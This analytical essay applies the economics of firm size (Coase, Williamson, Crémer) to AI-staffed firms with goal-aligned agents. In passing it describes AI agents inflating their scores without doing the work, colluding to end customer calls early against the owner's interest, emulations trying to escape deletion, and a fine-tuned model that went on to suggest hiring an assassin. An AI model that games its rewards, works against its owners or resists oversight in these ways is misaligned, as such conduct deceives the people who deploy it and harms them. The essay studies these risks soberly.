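# Why firms stop growing, and what that says about unified control by AI

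## Why one firm does not produce everything

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why businesses exist, what they make themselves and what they buy from others, and how large they grow. For a long time, textbooks described a business only as something that turns inputs into outputs, and assumed that technology determined its size. Technology does explain why a steelworks is bigger than a bakery, but it explains much less about the size of firms, because one owner can run a hundred steelworks and a thousand bakeries, and in principle could run everything.

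No firm produces everything, and economists have argued for about a century over why. Unified control, meaning one authority with the final say over activities that separate owners could run, has always had to work through human managers and employees. If human failings are what keep firms small, an organization staffed by AI systems might grow far past today's limits.

### Why there are firms at all

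Prices can coordinate a great deal of work with nobody in charge. When a material sells for more in one trade than in another, its owners sell it where the price is higher, and the gap closes. Inside a firm, a workman may move from one department to another because he is ordered to, without any change in relative prices. The British economist Ronald Coase (1937) gave this example in *The Nature of the Firm* and took the replacement of prices by orders as the distinguishing mark of a firm. He then asked why anyone would pay for managers if prices do the same job.

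Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call the costs of arranging an exchange transaction costs, which include the costs of finding a partner and of agreeing, adapting and enforcing terms. An owner who hires a worker replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker accepts directions, within limits, in return for pay.

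Coase emphasized long-term contracts. Someone who buys a service for several years cannot foresee exactly what she will need, so the contract sets only the outer limits and she decides the details later. Once the buyer directs the work in this way, the relationship has become a firm or something close to one, though Coase admitted that there is no sharp line. He expected this to happen more with labour than with goods, because a buyer can usually describe the main features of goods in advance. He also noted that a sales tax applies to trade between firms but not to the same transfer within one. This rewards owners for merging, though he doubted that such rules had brought firms into existence.

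Frank Knight, the American economist whose work Coase was answering, explained firms by uncertainty instead. In his account, confident people take on the risk of a venture, guarantee the cautious a fixed income, and insist on directing their work in exchange. Coase replied that people with better judgment can sell it as advice, or profit from it by trading, without directing anyone. He also pointed out that a contractor gets a guaranteed sum for a finished job without working under a boss. The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but uncertainty still matters in Coase's own account because it makes the details of a long contract impossible to write down.

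### Why there is any market left

Coase argued that firms exist because organizing production under one owner saves money. That made it puzzling that markets still exist, so he asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

Coase measured the size of a firm by the number of transactions its owner organizes. The owner keeps adding transactions as long as organizing the next one inside the firm costs less than either making the same exchange on the open market or having another firm organize it. Growth stops when the inside cost equals the lower of those two costs. Suppose a market exchange costs 10 to arrange, and organizing inside the firm costs 4 for the first transaction, 5 for the second, and 1 more for each one after that. The seventh transaction costs 10, so the firm stops growing there. If a rival with fewer transactions to manage could organize them for 8 each, the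 firm would stop at the fifth.

Owners need not calculate any of this. Coase pictured them experimenting with controlling a little more or a little less, always able to fall back on the open market if they did worse than it would. In a footnote, he compared firms with state planning. Both replace prices with direction, he wrote, but a government imposes its plan on an industry, while firms arise voluntarily because they are the cheaper method. A firm can be judged cheaper only by comparison with something outside it.

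Two firms can stay separate even when either could handle the sale between them internally for less than it costs on the market. Coase explains that the buyer, firm A, cannot absorb only that sale. The seller, firm B, runs several stages of production, and unless A takes over all of them, it still has to buy something from B. Suppose the sale costs 10 to arrange on the market, B organizes its whole business for 50, and A, already large, would need 65 to organize the same work. Merging would save 10 but add 15, so the firms stay separate.

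The argument works only if I(n) rises. Coase saw that it was not enough for some exchanges to be cheaper on a market, because a single firm could still own everything that markets handle badly. A firm can also keep growing after its product stops selling at a good price, by adding a second product. E. A. G. Robinson, a Cambridge economist, had explained the survival of small firms by the limited market for their products, and Coase called his conclusion "definitely wrong". Coase imagined a town with industries in rings around it and an owner expanding within one ring. Each extension of the same business is farther away and costs more to organize, until adding a different business nearby becomes cheaper. Rising costs in one line of production therefore lead the owner into another line, and do not by themselves limit the firm's total size.

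So what does make organizing dearer as a firm grows? Coase gave three reasons.

- **Organizing costs rise.** Each additional transaction may take more of the owner's effort to organize than the one before it.
- **Resources go to worse uses.** With more to direct, the owner may fail to put people and materials where they are worth most. Here the loss is waste, and it counts against growth just as a management bill would.
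- **Inputs become dearer.** A small firm may have "other advantages" for the people who work in it, so that a large one has to pay more. Coase cites a common claim about managers, who are said to prefer heading a small independent business to heading a department in a big one.

Coase thought economists meant rising organizing costs and misplaced resources when they spoke of "diminishing returns to management", and he found it hard to say whether these or more expensive inputs mattered more. All of the losses from managing grow when activities are further apart or less alike, and when prices are more likely to change. Inventions can reduce these losses. The telephone lets an owner direct work at a distance, which favours larger firms, but if it cuts the cost of trading by even more, firms shrink. AI's effect on firm size likewise depends on whether it lowers the cost of managing or the cost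 of trading by more.

Coase conceded that this part of his paper was brief and incomplete. He claimed that owners get worse at managing as they take on more, which is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it and said little about the mechanism.

### Knight, Robinson and the missing evidence

Knight had raised the problem earlier, in a 1933 preface that Coase quotes. He called the relation between a firm's efficiency and its size one of the most serious problems of economic theory. The prospect of monopoly profit, he argued, gives every firm a reason to expand without end, so competition can survive only if something equally strong makes firms less efficient as they grow. Knight suspected that the relation depended more on personality and historical accident than on any general principle, and Coase's paper is partly an attempt to prove him wrong.

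In *The Structure of Competitive Industry* (1931), Robinson named five things that determine the best size for a firm, which the blog post *The division of labour and the firm* (2016) lists as technique, management, finance, marketing and the risk of fluctuations. Each has its own ideal size, and an actual firm has to reconcile them. For example, a firm might need to be large to use machinery efficiently but small to be managed well. Robinson therefore treats management as one of several influences on firm size, while Coase treats it as the main one.

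Knight complained in 1921 that economists often mentioned diminishing returns to management but hardly ever studied them. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, quotes the complaint and found little improvement three quarters of a century later, with only about 60 works that dealt with the subject in any substance. Some economists had doubted that management has diminishing returns at all. Canbäck replies that if size brought no penalty, there ought to be firms with ten or a hundred million employees, yet Wal-Mart, the largest company in the United States, had 910,000 in 1998.

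That inference is reasonable but loose. Antitrust law also blocks some mergers, although it can hardly explain why firms too small for any regulator to notice buy what they could make themselves. The cost data that Canbäck reviews fit Coase's picture imperfectly. The cost of each unit tends to stay level over a wide range of output, rather than rising soon after it falls, and turns upward only at very high output, if at all. This would explain how large and small firms coexist in one industry, and it suggests that whatever limits firms is weak over a wide range of sizes. Canbäck concluded from the literature that large size hurts a firm's ability to grow more than it hurts profits, and that the published findings are consistent with bureaucratic explanations of the limit. He notes that "not rejected" would be more accurate than the "confirmed" in his tables.

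Coase's rule places a firm's boundary where the costs balance, but if nobody can measure those costs independently, any boundary will seem to confirm the rule. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson acknowledges that economists could invoke some transaction cost to explain anything after the fact. He therefore tried to predict which transactions firms bring in-house. A buyer of standard screws can easily change suppliers, so he expected firms to buy screws on the market. When a supplier has built machinery useful to only one customer, the two depend on each other, and either can exploit the other when circumstances change. Williamson expected common ownership in such cases. He counts more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and calls them broadly corroborative, though he founded this line of research and so is not a neutral judge. More importantly, his prediction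 concerns which transactions a firm brings in-house, and helps much less in explaining what stops it from bringing in more.

### Some vocabulary

Later economists rebuilt the argument out of a few ideas that Coase had only touched on.

A *principal* is the party for whom work is done, and an *agent* is the party who does it and may have other interests. For example, shareholders are principals to a chief executive, who may want a bigger office than they would choose to pay for. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) described the corporation in similar terms, with the manager making decisions for a fixed salary while the stockholders bear the risk. Knight thought this separation was partly an illusion, because the stockholders make the decision that matters, which is choosing the manager. The same is true at lower levels, where superintendents choose foremen and foremen choose workers,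 so control in a large organization consists mostly of judging other people's judgment.

*Incentive intensity* is the share of the gains from a person's effort that the person keeps. A baker who owns her shop keeps the profit on every extra loaf she sells, but if she sells the shop and stays on as its salaried manager, she keeps none of it. Williamson treats strong incentives as typical of markets and weak ones as typical of firms.

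An *incomplete contract* does not cover every circumstance. A school's catering contract might fix the price of lunch for five years without covering a year in which the school has to close. Williamson holds that every complex contract is incomplete, because people can think through only so much in advance. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see the same difficulty in AI, because a designer cannot specify the right reward for every situation, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is pursuing. This is a problem between people and their AI systems, and whether many AI systems would disagree with one another is a separate question.

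A *multidivisional firm* consists of semi-independent divisions under a head office that allocates capital and judges results. A company might run its trucks and its motorcycles as two businesses, each with its own accounts, and give next year's investment to whichever has done better. Canbäck's survey describes this form as a way to reduce the drawbacks of size, which makes it about as close as real companies come to combining the independence of separate firms with the control of a single one.

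### Conflicting interests, or the work itself

In his lecture, Williamson asks a harder version of the old question, which he credits to Knight and Coase: why can't a large firm do everything that a collection of smaller firms does, and more? Coase could answer that the owner gets overstretched, but an owner who buys a business and steps in only where doing so would be profitable has hardly anything extra to manage. Williamson argues that this arrangement fails because it depends on four promises that the buyer and the seller of the business cannot make binding.

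This explanation differs in kind from Coase's, because none of his reasons requires anyone to lie, shirk or break a promise. An owner whose staff were entirely devoted to her could still run out of attention or send steel to the wrong factory. Higher input prices, however, do depend on what people want for themselves, such as being their own boss. Coase's claim that organizing costs rise is ambiguous. The thousandth transaction may be harder to organize than the tenth because the owner's reports come from people with something to gain by shading them, or because there are too many honest reports to read. Coase does not say which he means, and the distinction may not matter much for human firms, since they always have both problems.

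The reason firms stop growing matters a good deal for a firm with a *goal-aligned workforce*, one whose members all give the same weight to the same outcomes in the world and have no separate stake. No human firm has ever had such a workforce, but a firm staffed by AI systems might. It would then be free of the limits that come from conflicting interests, but not of those that come from the work of coordinating. The question is which of the known limits on firms belong to each group.

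## Williamson's selective-intervention argument

Suppose a car maker buys its door-handle supplier and has the managers there keep the same customers, prices and pay. Running an acquired unit exactly as it ran when it was independent is called *replication*. If the car maker can do this, the merged firm earns at least as much as the two companies earned apart. Under *selective intervention*, head office also steps in whenever coordinating the two businesses would bring a net gain, and at no other time. The merged firm then sometimes earns more.

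Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, built his chapter on the limits of firms around the selective-intervention thought experiment. He also applied it to mergers between rivals and between unrelated businesses, because there is nearly always some small saving to make, if only in managing cash. If every acquisition brings a small gain, a firm should keep acquiring others until, antitrust law aside, it owns everything.

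Let *s* be what the two companies earn together in a given year as separate firms, and *m* what they would earn if head office intervened, after paying for the intervention. A merged firm that can both replicate and intervene selectively earns the larger of the two each year, so its average earnings cannot be lower than the average of *s*. Suppose the companies earn 100 together every year as separate firms. In one year out of five a joint redesign would raise that to 120, but separate firms do not carry it out because they cannot agree on who should pay for it. They average 100 apart and 104 merged.

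The argument is valid but its conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false. Either the acquired unit cannot run as it did before, or head office cannot limit itself to interventions that produce a net gain.

Some economists have relied on this reasoning. Lewis (1983), in *Preemption, Divestiture, and Forward Contracting in a Market Dominated by a Single Firm*, asked whether a dominant producer can hold its market when more of an essential input, such as a natural resource, becomes available to outsiders. In a passage that Williamson quotes, Lewis argues that the leader will always value the input more than a newcomer would, because it can use the input "exactly as the entrant would have used it" and can usually do better by coordinating it with what it already owns. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, showed that the standard arguments for lasting monopoly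 break down when new capacity arrives in many batches, because keeping rivals out at one stage changes the cost of keeping them out later. This weakens the prediction that the leader will hold its market, but it concerns the cost of outbidding newcomers and leaves Lewis's premise intact. Williamson questions the premise itself, objecting that the large firm may be unable to copy what newcomers do.

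### Why an overstretched owner is not enough

Coase and Knight both thought that managers do worse as they take on more. Williamson replied that merging two firms adds no uncertainty to the world, and may remove some, since the two no longer have to guess each other's moves. The merger also doesn't force any decision up to the owner, because the people who made it before can go on making it. The owner gets overstretched only by insisting on deciding things that others could decide.

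He applied the same objection to his own earlier theory, which relied on *control loss*, the distortion of instructions and reports as they pass through layers of management. That theory assumed that everything important travels to the top and back, but a head office that mostly leaves its units alone sends few instructions that could be distorted.

Lost economies of scale don't explain why firms stop growing either. An outside supplier with many customers may produce more cheaply than a buyer's own small plant, but the buyer can acquire that supplier and tell it to keep serving everyone. Williamson admits in a footnote that the buyer's rivals might not want to order from a competitor's subsidiary. The buyer could solve that by acquiring the rivals too, which would make the limit on firm size even harder to explain.

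### The four promises

In Williamson's version of the merger, the buyer pays an agreed price for the supplier's assets, and the two sides set a formula for pricing future deliveries. The former owner stays on as manager of the division and keeps its profits. She runs it as before, except that she must accept any change the buyer orders or lose her job. Williamson assumes that the business's value comes from its specialized machines. If it came from the manager's own skills, she could keep bargaining as if she had never sold, and the buyer's orders would have little effect.

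The arrangement depends on four promises, which Williamson set out most compactly in his Nobel lecture.

The buyer promises that the supplier will go on keeping its net receipts, meaning its revenue less running costs and charges for upkeep, wear and overheads. This is meant to preserve the incentive intensity of an owner-run business, but the buyer now controls the accounts. Suppose the division sells 10,000 handles at 5 each and makes them for 4 each, so the manager keeps 10,000. If the buyer cuts the internal price to 4.50 and charges each handle another 0.20 in overheads, she keeps 3,000 for the same work. Fixing the price permanently would not protect her, because costs change and somebody has to reset it. She also can't refuse a bad price and withdraw her machines, as an independent supplier could, because she no longer owns them. Even if she has a guarantee of employment, the buyer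 can move her to another post. A sensible seller therefore gives the promise little weight and demands full value at the time of the sale.

Williamson repeats a story from the economist Branko Horvat about a computer centre in a socialist enterprise that could not cover its costs. The enterprise's council promised the staff a share of any improvement, and the centre's results improved dramatically under a capable new manager. The council then abandoned the scheme, saying it had not known the centre could do so well and could not tolerate its staff earning more than others. The centre went back to making losses. Because no private owner was involved, the story suggests that resentment among colleagues, as well as greed, can lead an organisation to break such a promise.

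The manager promises in turn to take due care of the machines she has just sold. Her income depends on this year's receipts, so she gains by running the machines hard and putting off maintenance, which leaves the repair bill to the buyer or her successor. Neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove, because machines also wear out under good care. The buyer can set maintenance rules and send inspectors, but inspectors are an expense that didn't exist when the same person owned and ran the machines. Concern for her reputation will restrain a manager only up to a point. Williamson reports this problem in New England factories around 1900, where owners let contractors run production on the premises for a negotiated price per piece. The buyer's promise to let the manager keep her receipts also undermines her promise of care, because the more faithfully the buyer keeps it, the more she gains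 by neglecting the machines. An independent owner doesn't face this conflict because she owns both the receipts and the machines.

The buyer also promises to intervene only when doing so brings a net gain, but it may claim that circumstances have changed when they have not. An order to put the car maker's handles ahead of other customers' might help the whole firm or only the car-making side, and the party that gives the order also judges which it is. Williamson's book argues that the promise can be broken honestly too, because managers regularly overrate their ability to handle complicated problems. Head office will therefore sometimes do harm with the best intentions. Missing a useful chance to intervene leaves the unit no worse off than if it had stayed independent, but a mistaken intervention leaves it worse off. Williamson recommends that a firm that knows it will meddle should refuse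 mergers that offer only small benefits, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

Finally, the buyer promises to report the gains from intervention candidly and to divide them as agreed. A gain is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe. Sharing causes trouble even when everyone agrees on the size of the gain. Suppose the handle division develops a cheaper latch after the car makers suggest it. An independent supplier could keep the profit and refuse any request for a fair share. Inside one firm, the division's manager would find the request much harder to refuse, because her windfall would make her colleagues' pay look low and head office has the power to even things out. She would then have less reason to pursue the next invention someone suggests.

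Even an honest buyer faces these difficulties. Unless it can easily prove that it has left the figures alone, its managers will suspect that it hasn't and will therefore try less hard.

All four are *commitment problems*, in which a promise is not believable because the person making it will later gain by breaking it. People often solve such problems with a contract and a judge. Williamson argues in his lecture that this would work here only if the buyer, the supplier and an arbiter who cost nothing to use all knew the same facts. Even if both parties know that the manager skipped the maintenance, an arbiter who cannot tell neglect from ordinary wear has no basis for a ruling. A merger also limits access to the courts, which will hear a dispute over prices or quality between two firms but not between two divisions of one firm. The former owner might still sue over the terms of the sale, but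 Williamson considers this costly and unreliable.

The merged firm can avoid the worst of this by paying the manager a salary and checking her work. She then has less reason to wear out the machines and less to lose from how the firm keeps its accounts. But she also has less reason to work hard, so the unit still does not run as it did before the merger.

### Salaried managers and office politics

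So far the supplier's owner has run the business, but most large companies are not run by their owners. If the handle company already had scattered shareholders and salaried managers, selling it would not weaken an owner's incentives, because no owner was running it. Williamson saw that this raises the puzzle again in a slightly different form. Why don't all companies with scattered shareholders merge into one?

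Williamson found that some differences between independent and merged firms remain. Shareholders in an independent company can step in when its results turn bad, while shareholders in a merged one see mostly combined results, so a weak division attracts less attention. Salaries tend to follow reported profits after a delay, and after a merger the buyer influences the reports. An independent supplier may promote the people who argue its case best against the buyer, while a merged firm is more likely to promote those who get along with everybody. Williamson conceded that these effects are more speculative than the ones he found in owner-run businesses, and probably weaker.

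He put more weight on bureaucracy. The lecture adds to the four promises that office politics now takes place in a larger firm, which gives more room for manoeuvring than a small one. The book supplies some of the mechanisms:

- A firm can drop an outside supplier of standard goods at the first failure, but it owes its own division an inquiry and probably a second chance. Some people take advantage of that.
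- Managers approve each other's projects in the expectation of favours later.
- A division that ought to close can survive by asking for one replacement machine at a time, so that nobody ever has to decide about the division as a whole.

Williamson's argument partly overlaps with work on internal lobbying, which economists have studied separately. Williamson called the literature on bureaucratic failure underdeveloped and described his examples as merely suggestive. The argument is therefore strongest when an owner sells the business she runs, and much weaker for mergers between large corporations.

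### Is replication impossible, or restraint?

Economists have disagreed about which premise Williamson rejected. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer 2010) distinguishes two readings. In the first, which Crémer finds in a summary of Williamson by the economist Scott Masten, restraint is impossible because an owner with the power to intervene will intervene when it should not. In the second, which he finds in Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, replication is impossible because no instruction from the owner can reproduce the incentives of an independent business.

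If head office could not limit itself to worthwhile interventions but could still bind itself never to intervene, the merged firm would do exactly as well as the separate companies. Merging can make things worse only if replication fails too. In the earlier example, if reduced effort and care in the handle division cost 6 a year, the merged firm averages 98, less than the 100 the companies earned apart. If they cost only 3, it averages 101 and the merger is still worthwhile.

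In practice the two failures are hard to separate, because a promise never to intervene is itself a promise of restraint, and a manager who expects head office to break it will already behave differently. Crémer does not try hard to separate them either, and he argues that every solution economists have proposed has the same core. In the older theory of contracts, the owner set the terms of pay and then had no further role, whereas in the newer models the owner "stays in the game" and can act later, so the manager plans around what the owner will do.

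So a kind owner would not be enough. Crémer cites a model of his own in which the owner can see directly whether a manager is able. The owner will not hold a bad result against a manager she knows is able, so that manager has less reason to work hard to prevent one. The owner takes nothing from anyone in this model, and the damage comes from what she knows. The manager, though, still has her own interests in being thought able and avoiding effort.

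### A cost of merging

The argument shows that merging has a drawback, but it does not show that firms must stay small, and Williamson never claimed that it did. He predicted common ownership in certain cases of mutual dependence, where he expected its benefits to outweigh the drawback.

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, thinks that "impossible" is a convoluted way of putting this. Several of Williamson's reasons, such as the neglected machines, show that owning a unit is costly, not that intervening in it is. The costs of ownership must then be weighed against the costs of staying separate, above all *hold-up*, where one firm demands better terms after the other has invested and become dependent on it. Foss also objects that followers of Williamson tend to assume that courts enforce promises between firms fairly well. Where courts are weak, a promise inside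 a firm may be more reliable, so he would expect more integration in such countries. He offers this as a conjecture without data, but the objection seems fair, because Williamson's ranking of firms and markets depends partly on the quality of the courts.

Crémer adds the reverse puzzle. Two firms that would gain by merging could instead sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, which seems to prove that no merger is ever worthwhile. Mergers happen constantly, so this proof must fail too, and for the same reason: the contract cannot reproduce the incentives that merging would create. If people could write and enforce perfect contracts, ownership would not matter.

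The four promises also don't determine how large a firm can get. A buyer with 100,000 employees that acquires the handle company faces much the same temptations as a buyer with 1,000. If each acquisition loses 3 from reduced effort and gains 4 from coordination, the buyer should keep acquiring similar companies until only loosely related businesses are left, where coordination gains too little to cover the loss. This limits which businesses a firm will want to own, but the tradeoff doesn't get worse merely because the firm is big. Of the difficulties Williamson lists, politics is the one he explicitly ties to firm size, and the one for which he had the least evidence.

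## What it would mean for every employee to share one goal

Williamson's four promises are hard to keep because the buyer and the manager of the acquired business want different things. If both cared only about how the whole firm did, the manager would look after the machines without an inspector, and the buyer would gain nothing by cutting her receipts. Several writers expect AI workers to share a goal in this way, but some mean copies of one model and others mean assistants that obey one person. The two kinds can behave quite differently when there is something to compete for.

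Let *x* be a full description of an outcome, written without the word "I", and let *uᵢ(x)* be the value that worker *i* places on that outcome. A workforce is goal-aligned if *uᵢ* is the same function for every worker. Two workers who both care about safety and output are not goal-aligned if they would give up different amounts of one for the other. Goal-aligned workers can differ in knowledge and skill, so they can still disagree about what will happen.

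### Two agents and one budget

Suppose a company has one block of computing time to hand out. One AI agent runs a battery project that would be worth 90 to the company with the block, and another runs a paint project that would be worth 30. Neither project is worth anything without the block.

Even if the two agents are copies of the same model, they can want different things, because a goal can contain the word "my". If each copy wants "my project" to succeed, the paint agent will still ask for the block because it prefers 30 to nothing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes this point about emulations, which are software models that mimic particular human brains. A person might care about the copies that descend from her but not about her "copy-siblings", who descend from the same original. Shulman also suggests that if A creates B and C and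 cares equally about both, A has a reason to make B and C care equally about each other. Copying alone doesn't provide a shared goal, so somebody has to instil it.

Agents that each maximize their own score have the same problem, even if the same formula produces both scores. The paint agent scores 30 with the block and 0 without it, so it argues for paint. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a version of this problem in a comment on Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). He expected principal-agent problems to return if, instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, developers built many AI services that were each optimized for one task. If the company scored both agents on its total results, they would agree about the block. But they would still be pursuing the score, so if they found a way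 to inflate it without doing the work, they would agree to do that.

Now suppose both agents obey the chief executive. If she told each of them to make its project succeed, the paint agent obeys her by competing for the block. If she asked each of them for the best use of the block, both name the battery project. Obedience therefore prevents only the conflicts that her orders anticipate. An agent might go further and try to do what she would want in cases she never mentioned, which AI researchers call being *intent-aligned* to her. An intent-aligned paint agent gives up the block once it can tell that she would rather have 90 than 30. This comes close to goal alignment, with her wishes as the shared goal, but an agent may care about being the one who pleases her, and agents like that would compete for her favor.

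If both agents want the company to produce as much value as possible, the paint agent compares 90 with 30 and gives up the block without an order from anyone. It may doubt that the battery project is worth 90, but then both agents gain by finding out, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Dai makes the same point about prices. A monopolist would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to her, but it can't rely on asking her, because she has a reason to name a low figure. Workers with the same values can ask each other what something is worth and believe the answer.

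### Knowing that the others agree

Agents can believe each other's reports only if they know that they share a goal. Suppose the paint agent can't see what the battery project is worth, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is worth 90 and an 80% chance that it is worth 10. The battery agent knows the truth and reports 90. If the paint agent is sure that they share a goal, it believes the report and hands over the block. If it thinks the battery agent would claim 90 whatever the truth, it learns nothing from the report, and its estimate stays at 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. That is less than the 30 that paint is worth, so it keeps the block for paint.

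Let *p* be the probability the paint agent assigns to the battery agent sharing its goal. An agent with the same goal reports 90 only when that is true, while any other agent always reports 90, so the paint agent hears 90 with probability 1 − 0.8*p*. It then values the battery project at 10 + 16/(1 − 0.8*p*), which exceeds 30 only if *p* is above one quarter. If *p* is lower, two agents with the same goal will compete for the block, and the company will lose 60 if paint wins.

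Distrust also gives an agent a reason to lie, even when it shares the common goal. Suppose the battery project is worth 50 and its agent expects others to discount its claims by half. They would read a truthful report of 50 as 25 and choose the paint project, so the agent serves the common goal better by claiming more. The agents therefore need to share a goal, know that they share it, and know that the others know.

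Shulman proposed a way to get this knowledge that isn't available to human employers. An emulation's owner could store its state, put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly until its loyalties were clear. The owner would then run only copies of that state and delete each one after a limited time, before experience could change its values. Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations that would accept this because they are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

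The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would be expensive. Copies of an emulation adapt to the different tasks they work on, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version with the best average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If the owner lets the copies specialize, their values may drift apart along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be costly. Hanson pointed out that evolution and human organizations both produce strong loyalty in small units, such as teams, but much less in large ones.

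That pattern comes from creatures that nobody could copy or reset, so it is weak evidence about software. The tradeoff between learning and staying the same is more troubling. Dai thought it would limit emulations more than AGI. Assigning each task to the emulation that does it best would produce a staff of different people, whereas copies of one AGI could each specialize and "probably" keep their common values. He gave no argument for that "probably", and copies whose values diverged would no longer share one goal.

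### From loyal workers to very large firms

A reader commenting on Dai's post noticed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage the reader quotes, Bostrom argues that bureaucracy and agency problems offset economies of scale in human organizations. He says an AI system might avoid much of this, because its modules "need not have individual preferences" that differ from those of the whole system. It could also keep secrets better, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. His argument covers only some of the costs of size, and it applies only to a system whose parts are in fact loyal.

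Shulman explained why loyal groups might also drive out everyone else. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert and start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, which he thought might multiply productivity several times on tasks of under an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted after each job, but emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Cheap copying would also push wages down until they barely paid for the hardware that emulations run on, and then even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computers.

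Hanson replied that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of these gains cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organizations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's. He seems right about the productivity gains, which depend more on emulations accepting deletion than on their sharing a goal. His reply does less to answer the point about loyalty inside a firm, where Williamson found contracts inadequate.

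Dai's argument about firms is the most direct of these. Large firms have an advantage in many industries, because they spread their fixed costs more widely or because a network is worth more when more people use it. Monopolies can also gain by merging. If a chip maker and a phone maker each charge well above cost, some phones worth making never get made, but a merged company can use its own chips at cost. Dai says the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies grow until that cost balances these gains. He then supposes that every worker is an AGI intent-aligned to the chief executive. Almost all the costs that come from differences in values would disappear, including those of monitoring, auditing and people proving their commitment to one another, and companies could grow much larger. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not control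 everything.

Shah found this compelling if people could build such systems, but he doubted that conflicting interests were the main trouble in large companies. In his own experience of working for them, the company's plan had been too large and complicated for him to understand, but he had not been at odds with the company. Explaining the whole plan might take a great deal of effort even if every worker were perfectly loyal.

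Dai answered with an idea he credited to Hanson. If workers and managers were fully aligned, each division could run just like a separate company, under a chief executive who "looks for rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities". Nobody would need to understand the whole plan. This is selective intervention again, and Dai in effect claims that goal alignment makes it work. He is right about much of it, because a manager who shares head office's goal takes care of the machines whoever owns them and tries just as hard whatever happens to her receipts. But a shared goal does not address Williamson's remaining worry, that head office would sincerely overrate its own judgment and step in when it should not.

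Shah raised another difficulty, that divisions of one company succeed or fail together, so the company can no longer learn from watching which independent firms succeed. He guessed that this effect was small. Dai pointed out that each division could keep its own accounts and that the chief executive could close one that lost money. Shah had been imagining that every division would be the only producer in its line, so there would be nothing to replace a closed one. By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why.

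The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, updated the argument for systems descended from today's language models. He imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and feeding what they learn back to a central version. He sees no principal-agent problem inside such a firm. Following Coase, he expects firms to grow much larger as organizing them becomes cheaper.

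Patel assumes that the copies care about the company's profits. Copies of an ambitious executive might instead each care about their own careers, for the same reason the two copies fought over the block. He also doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. In a footnote he adds that the principal-agent problem between the firm's AI managers and its shareholders would get worse, since the managers would know everything and the shareholders no more than they do now. Employees can all share a goal that the firm's owners do not. Patel put his confidence in the whole picture at 25%.

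Hadfield and Koh, writing as economists, list the usual explanations for why firms stop growing and observe that the obstacles seem "*intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". People pass on knowledge slowly and can't put all of it into words, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, whereas a designer can "ostensibly" choose an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk and needs no monitoring. Only the claim about rewards concerns shared goals, since faster communication would help even workers whose goals differed, and "ostensibly" is a significant qualification to that claim.

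### What a reward leaves out

The main reason for doubt comes from Hadfield and Koh's own comparison of a reward to an incomplete contract. If a school's contract with its caterer doesn't cover a closure, the two can still turn to common sense, custom or a judge. An AI agent in a situation its reward doesn't cover acts on whatever its training happened to produce.

Suppose a company rewards its service agents for the number of customers they serve, an example Hadfield and Koh give of the narrow goals that AI agents tend to have now. The agents may learn to end calls early. If they have come to value the company's total number of completed calls, they will help each other do this, and they will share a goal that differs from the owner's. If each has come to value its own number of calls, they will also compete for the easy customers. Patel's shareholders have the first problem, but only the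 second, competition between agents, brings back the office politics and internal bargaining that hold human firms back.

Giving every agent the same reward does not guarantee that they share a goal, because the same reward can produce different goals. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers further trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then also suggested that a user unhappy with their spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before the extra training. This is an extreme case because the task itself was harmful, and ordinary specialization may have no such effect. But it shows that training for one narrow skill can change much more than that skill, while Dai's copies are supposed to specialize without changing their values.

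The chapter also reports mixed evidence on whether current models have stable preferences. In some experiments their choices resemble those of a consistent decision maker, but some researchers dispute that their preferences are stable or easy to steer. If a model's preferences shift with the wording of its instructions, two copies with different assignments could rank the same outcomes differently.

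Hadfield and Koh also discuss how to get AI agents in one firm to cooperate, and they consider tools that people use when their interests differ. They cite work in which AI agents that learn by trial and error cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. They ask how to build agents that can fill the gaps in an agreement by relying on shared norms, as colleagues do. They also ask what kind of money or record-keeping would let agents repay one another for help, though agents that shared one goal would not need repayment.

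## Weakened incentives and the owner's promise to stay out

A human manager wants to be repaid for her effort, and a merger can fail because she doubts she will be. Suppose the manager of the door-handle business can look after its machines and customers properly, which takes time and trouble that she values at 30 and adds 50 to what the business earns. While she owns the business, she keeps the 50, so she takes care and the net gain is 20.

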